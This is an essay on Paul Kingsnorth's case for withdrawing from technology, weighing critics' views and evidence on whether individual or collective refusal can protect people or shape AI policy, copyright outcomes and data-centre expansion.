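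Scott argues that the hill peoples of Zomia were escapees, though lowland states had long regarded them as primitives whom progress had left behind. Over two thousand years, people fled to the hills from slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war in the valleys. They traded with lowland towns and sometimes raided them, but they lived in ways that made them hard for states to absorb.

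One of those ways was to scatter. The historian Malcolm Yapp coined the term "jellyfish tribes" for peoples with no centre for an enemy to capture. When the British tried to subdue the Kachin and Palaung in the 1890s, they could not defeat a king and take over his kingdom, and an official complained that they had to attack "hill by hill". The Berbers of North Africa summed up the same tactic in the motto "divide that ye be not ruled".

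Kingsnorth wants modern people to build "cultures of refusal" on this pattern, with economies and customs that the state cannot easily absorb. He offers two ways to do it, based on a twelfth-century Chinese document. It divides the Li people into the raw, who lived in the mountains and supplied no labour to the state, and the cooked, who had submitted to its authority. Officials suspected the cooked Li of secretly helping the raw. For Kingsnorth, a remote monastery without electricity or internet is raw, and Mark Boyle's hut would presumably qualify too. Most people can only be cooked. They live inside the system and look like good citizens while they set up small publishers, grow food or find allies, some of them online.

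Kingsnorth raises the main difficulties himself. Modern states are using new technology to rapidly absorb the peoples of Zomia. Few people could retreat to the margins even if they wanted to. The intentional communities that sprang up after the 1960s "failed to create utopia". He answers that utopia should never be the goal, and that "some form of free survival" is enough.

This lowers the standard without showing how a new community would meet it. Many of the earlier communities failed to survive, let alone reach utopia. Kingsnorth could have used the four Ps to suggest that many of them failed because they had no common past or religion to hold them together when the enthusiasm wore off, but he doesn't develop the point.

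The first difficulty is more serious. Scattering made the hill peoples expensive to conquer, though not impossible, and states often had other priorities. Today a state can use a phone network or a digital payment system to monitor a thousand scattered households almost as cheaply as a thousand in one town, so a jellyfish tribe loses much of its advantage unless it also stays off the network. Kingsnorth accepts that online meeting places are useful to people who want to evade the state but can also be a trap.

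The two halves of his advice also conflict. Crisis points out that the hill peoples relied on mobility and on "loose and shifting identities", which are not much help to families rooted in one place. A family with an orchard, a parish and elderly neighbours cannot flee into the hills to escape taxes. Cooked barbarians avoid this conflict by staying put, but they pay taxes, one of the things the hill peoples were fleeing. They may keep their own culture and habits of mind, which is worth having but much less than Scott's fugitives wanted.

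Rhys Laverty, who reviewed the book for Mere Orthodoxy, thinks the raw and the cooked are good models for individuals and small communities, but asks whether a whole society could live humanely with digital technology. He argues that Western societies restrained sex, money and violence to some extent and might one day restrain digital technology too, though perhaps only after a catastrophe.

### The Benedict Option

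Readers often connect Kingsnorth's advice with the Benedict Option, a proposal by the American conservative writer Rod Dreher. As Commonweal summarises it, Dreher believes that a "flood of secularism" is destroying the family and bringing on a new dark age. He wants Christians, including families, to form committed communities that preserve the faith, as the monasteries founded by Saint Benedict did after Roman civilisation collapsed.

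Dreher drew the comparison himself, before Kingsnorth became a Christian. In The American Conservative's *St. Benedict & The Dark Mountain*, he wrote that Kingsnorth's essays tracked closely with his own ideas. The Dark Mountain writers had given up trying to avert ecological collapse, as Dreher had with the collapse of Christian culture. He thought that both could only be "ridden out as best we can", and that people who understood this early could help their communities through it. He also noted that Kingsnorth's view was wider than his own concern with religion and culture in the West.

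Kingsnorth does not seem to have endorsed the Benedict Option by name. When Dreher brought it up in the 2020 interview, Kingsnorth criticized the belief in progress without addressing the proposal. The European Conservative's interviewer suspected that Kingsnorth would agree with much of Dreher's work. In 2024 Kingsnorth published an essay called "The Moses Option", a title that seems to echo Dreher's. In the extracts in Upcarta's *The Moses Option*, he warns that trying to save the world may destroy it, while sacrificing oneself for the world may save it.

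Kingsnorth and Dreher both expect collapse, distrust conventional politics and recommend small communities with a serious religious life. Kingsnorth also admires early monks, and thinks that Skellig Michael, the rocky Irish island where they settled in the sixth century, offers "some model for future Christianity". But Dreher sees the main threats as secularism and the sexual revolution, while Kingsnorth sees them as the state and technology. They also disagree about the barbarians, since Kingsnorth wants his readers to join them and Dreher describes Benedict as saving the faith from them.

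Kingsnorth also refuses to defend "Christian civilisation". He explained why in the October 2024 Erasmus Lecture, which the American religious magazine First Things runs annually and which it published as *Against Christian Civilization*. He chiefly criticises the writer Ayaan Hirsi Ali and the psychologist Jordan Peterson. Hirsi Ali had explained her conversion largely as a response to threats from China, Russia, Islamism and "woke ideology". Peterson had made a film telling churches what they were for, and Kingsnorth notes that it never mentions Jesus. He calls their approach "civilizational Christianity" and objects that it treats the faith as a weapon, regardless of whether it is true.

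In the lecture, Kingsnorth goes further and suggests that civilisation is part of the problem. In Genesis, God puts people in a garden, and cities appear only after the Fall. When God comes to earth, he comes as a poor carpenter, and the city kills him. American Reformer's *Revealing the City of God* agrees with Kingsnorth about using religion as a tool but rejects this larger argument. It points out that a garden is already a cultivated place, and that civilisation could come after sin without being sinful. It adds that any Christian community will have to deal with culture and politics. This applies to Kingsnorth's small communities too, which would need rules and some way to enforce them.

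The lecture and the four Ps are also in some tension. If prayer is listed among the things a healthy culture needs, Kingsnorth may seem to recommend religion for its social benefits, much as Hirsi Ali does. He responds by treating culture as a by-product. The blog ayjay, in *Paul Kingsnorth*, quotes him saying that the Christians who lived through the fall of Rome weren't trying to build Christendom, only "to worship the true God". On this view, people who pray may get a culture as well, but probably only if they pray for God's sake. This is consistent, but it means that prayer cannot be part of a plan to rebuild society, although the definition of reactionary radicalism makes it sound as if it is.

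### What happens to the neighbours

In *Faithful Without Escape*, Jonny Pollock, a pastor who lives about twenty minutes from Kingsnorth, admires Kingsnorth's diagnosis. But his congregation includes renters, carers and shift workers who cannot buy land or teach their children at home. He argues that if pastors present these practices as the faithful response, churches will divide into people who can afford to resist and people who feel guilty because they can't. Pollock's son has type 1 diabetes and depends on an insulin pump that runs on an algorithm and sends alerts to the family's phones. The boy tells his parents "it's keeping me alive!" when they try to separate him from his phone.

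Pollock also thinks the book neglects ordinary church life. He says the first Christians stayed in the Roman economy. They worked, paid taxes and ate with people unlike themselves, and a church that does this is "how roots actually grow".

Kingsnorth told Mere Orthodoxy that fleeing to the hills is a good idea but that "there's no guarantee that that's going to last very long", because the satellites, cables and phone networks are everywhere. His rural neighbours have smartphones too, and cut their hedges with tractors. He said in 2021 that he was working with family and friends to build a local community, which he called a long, slow process. He also said that Christians would have to try very hard to love their neighbours, adding that "we're all terrible at it".

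Kingsnorth hopes that such communities will help other people by example. He suggests that the early church, though illegal, grew because Christians lived in a way that others wanted to share, and he cites the Gospel invitation to "come and see". But as American Reformer observes, Christianity began in cities, where neighbours could see it every day and join without buying land. People also need to be able to afford to follow the example, and Pollock, who has gone through Kingsnorth's book twice and agrees with much of it, can't afford the land.

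## Whether withdrawal can influence how AI is developed and governed

A family could follow all of Kingsnorth's advice and still have to deal with employers, hospitals and government offices that use AI. Several critics complain that he offers no way to influence such institutions. Set out in full, the argument against withdrawal would be:

1. A few companies and states control the development of AI.
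2. AI affects people who refuse to use it.
3. People can change those effects only through law, bargaining or organised pressure.
4. People who withdraw give up those means.

If this argument is right, withdrawal makes no difference to how AI turns out. No reviewer of *Against the Machine* seems to have made the whole argument, and those who make parts of it are mostly writing about politics in general, not AI policy.

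### What the critics say

Kingsnorth would agree that a few companies control AI and that nobody can fully escape it. In *Writers Against AI*, he says that Amodei's story of progress "has all the money and power behind it", and in the Free Press essay he says of the new technology that "Nobody has to consent." Brookings' *We should all be Luddites*, which does not discuss Kingsnorth, describes AI entering workplaces, schools and public services "with little democratic oversight". Justin Ariel Bailey, a theologian who reviewed the book in Christianity Today's *One Machine to Rule Them All*, asks how far people can opt out at all. He teaches at a university and his wife works in health care, and both have to use large software systems at work.

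It is harder to find anyone who says that only law, bargaining or organised pressure can change AI. Ryan Fazio comes closest in *Paul Kingsnorth, “Against the Machine”*, though his point is about culture and politics generally. Kingsnorth wants people to stop believing the story of progress and look for a better one, and Fazio replies that a story takes hold only among people who share "institutions, solidarities, a collective life". Andrew Perlot mentions regulating technology in his Substack review of the book. He suspects that Kingsnorth avoids the subject because regulation would require the large institutions he dislikes.

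More critics object to the retreat itself. Fazio calls Kingsnorth's proposals "individual retreats" and his weapons "essentially private". In *What Moloch Wants*, published in Cleveland Review of Books, Aaron Labaree says that Kingsnorth rejects states without explaining how people would keep medical science and civic order, and that shouting about culture is easier than solving problems. Fairchild, the technology lawyer who found Kingsnorth's practical advice too mild for his language about the Antichrist, ends his Wayfare review with a call "to build instead of retreat". He wants people to work on refining technology so that it helps end poverty and bring people together.

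Fairchild doesn't say what to build, and this matters a great deal for AI. Someone could take an active part by drafting safety laws or by joining an AI company, hoping to make its products safer. Kingsnorth scorns the second course, pointing out that Amodei warns about "world-ending machines" while building them. Even if this is unfair to Amodei, taking part may speed up what one hoped to restrain.

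The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people who withdraw give up the means of political action. People who give up their smartphones can still vote and attend planning meetings. Someone living like Mark Boyle, with no phone or internet, would find it harder to organise a campaign, but most of Kingsnorth's readers will only set limits on the technology they use. Some of the groups he admires were also politically active. Charles Repp, in *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, notes that they include Mexico's Zapatistas and Brazil's landless workers' movement, which confronted landowners and the state directly. But Repp thinks Kingsnorth prescribes disengagement for people who have no traditional way of life left to defend.

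Kingsnorth discourages people from using the political means they have. In the UnHerd essay, he asks readers to move beyond "pat political formulations of 'resistance'" and says that the state can sometimes be evaded but never conquered or replaced. A reader who believed this would probably not put much effort into lobbying a member of parliament about AI.

### What Kingsnorth says about his aims

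Kingsnorth can reply that steering AI was never the purpose. In the same essay he says the goal is survival "in order to uphold the values of a true human life". He compares those who withdraw to mice among dinosaurs. The mice avoid the dinosaurs rather than attack them, get on with their work and wait for the meteor. In *How We Lost Ourselves to Technology*, the journalist Bari Weiss asked him how to live a life of meaning, and he told her there was "no five-point plan to save the world" and "no manifesto for everybody".

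He also thinks the political route is closed. In March 2023 thousands of scientists, technology developers and business leaders signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. Kingsnorth wrote in the Free Press essay that the moratorium had not happened, "and it never will." He has been right so far, but people have kept asking. Late in 2025 a broad coalition demanded a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there was both scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has 71,390 signatures. Chase Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories, along with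 Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. In Britain, Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urged the government to lead a pause.

Kingsnorth does not seem to have backed this statement or any law, pause or ban on AI. *Writers Against AI* asks for pledges and does not mention legislation. He came nearest to supporting a forcible halt when he spoke to Sayers about bombing data centres. He said that he still more or less believes in non-violent direct action, and that destroying a technology that will destroy life is justified if nobody gets hurt. But he could not see how to apply this to a global network with "no central computer that you can just hit with a pickaxe". He asked himself whether people should bomb data centres or read Iain McGilchrist on ways of seeing, and answered "Probably both, but I don't know."

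Kingsnorth's pessimism about a moratorium is reasonable as a forecast, because rival companies and countries all have reasons not to stop first. But "never" is much stronger than the evidence supports, and saying it could help prevent a moratorium by discouraging his readers, who are the sort of people a campaign for a pause would hope to recruit.

Kingsnorth is also not always as modest about his aims as the mice suggest. In a passage Fazio quotes from the book, he says that the first step towards the Machine's "dismantling" is to stop believing its story. People who only want to survive the Machine don't need to dismantle it. But since Kingsnorth says that changed beliefs will help to bring it down, critics can fairly ask how they would do so.

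### Perlot's objection about scale

Perlot opens his review with the sentence "We'll die by the billions if Paul Kingsnorth gets his way." He imagines asking Kingsnorth how far back we would have to go. Smartphones and social media existed before 2015, the internet before 1995, mass trade before 1960 and fossil fuels before 1920, so Perlot arrives at the High Middle Ages. A world with that economy could not supply today's population with enough food, medicine or winter fuel, and Perlot says Kingsnorth does not address this.

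This mostly fails as an objection to Kingsnorth's advice. He doesn't want to restore a past age, and he doesn't ask everyone to live like Boyle. A way of life can be good for some people even if it would be disastrous for everyone to adopt it. Humanity would die out if everyone became a monk, but few people think that is a good argument against monasteries. Much of his advice would also be fairly harmless on a large scale. Billions of people could turn off their computers at weekends and grow some vegetables without anyone starving, provided hospitals and power stations kept running.

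This criticism has more force against Kingsnorth's hopes for the Machine's end. John Gray, writing in the New Statesman (2025), argues that history gives no reason to expect a healthier society after a technological collapse, and that "an epoch of barbarism" is more likely. Kingsnorth does not propose to cause the collapse, so he would not be responsible for the deaths. But anyone who hopes for a better world afterward should ask what would happen to the billions of people who depend on the Machine, and he does not.

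Perlot also complains, more usefully, that Kingsnorth writes vaguely about people living on the margins but suggests no policies that would help them do it. Perlot doesn't list any either, but some are easy to think of and wouldn't require anyone to defeat the state. Governments could protect the right to pay in cash and to deal with public offices on paper, and planning rules could allow small, simple houses on farmland.

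### Does refusal protect the person who refuses?

Kingsnorth and his critics disagree partly because they mean different things when they discuss whether refusal "works". Refusal may protect the person who refuses, change what other people want or think normal, or change policy. Evidence that it does one of these is not evidence that it does the others.

The strongest argument for withdrawal, within limits, is that it protects the people who withdraw. The trial in which people blocked the internet on their phones suggests that cutting down helps those who want to do so. A novelist who never lets a chatbot write for her will keep her own style. These benefits do not depend on what OpenAI or the European Union does.

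But refusal protects people only from harms that come through their own use. Kingsnorth had no dealings with Anthropic when it used pirated copies of his novels to train its models. "Nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, are a nastier example. A woman who has never owned a smartphone is no safer from them, because other people can photograph her and run the app.

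The freedom to refuse also depends on law. Kingsnorth writes that nobody can make people use AI, "not yet, at least." If an employer requires AI use, or a welfare office accepts claims only through a chatbot, someone who refuses may lose their income. Governments decide on his own red lines, such as digital health passes and state digital currencies, so people who want to refuse them have a direct interest in the politics he tells them to evade.

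### Can refusal change what other people do?

Someone who refuses alone may influence a few acquaintances. A reviewer for Public Discourse, an American online journal, emailed Kingsnorth and got an automatic reply listing the days and hours when he uses his computer. The reviewer was impressed and suggested that sceptical readers try something similar. It seems to Labaree that all the talk about digital addiction has made no difference, and that people gaze into their phones more eagerly than ever.

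In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram to understand why people might keep using something they would rather be without. Economists usually value a product by finding out what people would pay for it while everyone else carries on as before. This leaves out any harm the product does to people who don't use it, such as the feeling of missing out.

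Suppose a student is better off when she and her friends all use TikTok than she would be if she alone gave it up, but would be better off still if nobody on campus had it. She will pay to keep her account, and the usual measure will make TikTok look good for her because it compares only the first two situations. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

They tested for it with more than 1,000 American college students, whose choices had real money at stake. Almost all the users would pay for access as things stood, according to Brookings (2026), which published a summary. Yet as Bursztyn and colleagues report, users would also pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives figures from a 2024 version of the study:

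| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount users would pay to eliminate it | $24 | $6 |
| Users worse off because it exists | 60% | 46% |
| All students, including non-users, who prefer a world without it | 57% | 58% |

The evidence of a trap is clearly stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average sum is small and slightly fewer than half of users were worse off.

These results favour refusing together over refusing alone. A student who quits by herself moves from *a* to *b* and is worse off by her own reckoning, while a whole campus that quits moves to *c*. Kingsnorth's advice to find like-minded people therefore makes more sense than his advice that everyone should draw their own lines. However, the experiment may exaggerate how much a student loses by quitting alone, because it measured what students would pay, not how they felt afterwards. In the phone trial,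 people who blocked the internet felt better on average even though their friends were still online. These participants had volunteered because they wanted to cut down, so they may have had less to lose.

The findings may not carry over to AI. Instagram is of little use to someone whose friends have all left, but a chatbot works just as well for its only user. Using AI could even become more valuable to someone who breaks a pact against it, because they would have an advantage over everyone who keeps the pact.

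In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom what they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to an AI platform for their teenager. The more other teenagers used AI, the more the parents would pay. They seem to be motivated more by fear of their children falling behind than by a wish to get them ahead. If they mainly wanted an advantage, one might expect them to pay most when few others had the tool. The finding is mildly encouraging for a local pact against AI homework, since each family that joins should make it easier for the next to do so.

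ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) is less encouraging about persuasion. Telling parents about the risks of AI changed their attitudes but not what they would pay. Kingsnorth writes mostly to change attitudes. If writers are like these parents, many could agree with *Writers Against AI* and still use a chatbot because their rivals do. His pledge could ease that pressure if enough people took it and others knew they had. He seems to see this, since he tells writers that "There's strength in numbers", but nobody is counting how many have taken the pledge.

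Even a large consumer boycott would leave AI companies with other customers, including employers, armies and governments. Investors also pay for much of AI's development because they expect future sales. Widespread refusal might slow the spread of AI in schools or publishing well before it affected what the leading laboratories build.

### What has changed policy

Kingsnorth's own victory over an AI company came through a court. He counts Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment over pirated books as a win for "the little guy", and says it is the largest copyright settlement in American history. The payment was less than half of one per cent of the company's value a few months later, which he puts at nearly $350 billion. Winning it took lawyers, a copyright statute and a judge, and a writer who used AI every day had the same claim as one who refused it.

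Anthropic paid a real penalty for having pirated books, but the settlement did not stop AI companies from training on books, and so far it has done little to limit future models. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, although one of them said that such copying will often be illegal.

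The European Union has gone further by banning nudification apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). It is only days old, so it is too early to say how well it works, but it gives people a protection that they could not have obtained by giving up their own phones. However, the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

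Opposition to data centres is closer to Kingsnorth's own politics, because it starts with people defending a place. Ireland is a good test of its influence. Murphy and Brodie's *Canary in the data mine* (2026) reports that data centres consumed 22% of the country's electricity in 2024 and have heavily influenced Irish climate activism and energy policy since the mid-2010s. Communities were organising to block new ones in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence spells a real climate disaster* (2026). Near the village of Rochfortbridge, residents put up placards against a data centre called Red Admiral. AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans* reports that the project has since stalled, though it is not clear how much the residents contributed to this. Engineering limits have also mattered. In December 2024, ABC News'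 *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs* reported that the grid operator had halted new data centres near Dublin until 2028 for fear of blackouts.

Kingsnorth does not seem to have commented on these campaigns, though they suit him. He started out protesting against roads, and he thinks that people who look after a piece of ground will defend it. Residents who know their neighbours and intend to stay have good reasons to attend a planning hearing. The rootedness he recommends could therefore make people more effective in politics, provided they don't also take his advice to evade the state.

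His warning to Sayers that someone will always build more data centres applies here. A company that fails in one village can try another, or another country, and the EU plans to triple its data-centre capacity. Local objectors can raise costs and cause delays, but they have little say over what the computers do. Friends of the Earth and An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, are therefore asking for a national moratorium on data centres, which would at least stop developers from moving to another Irish village.
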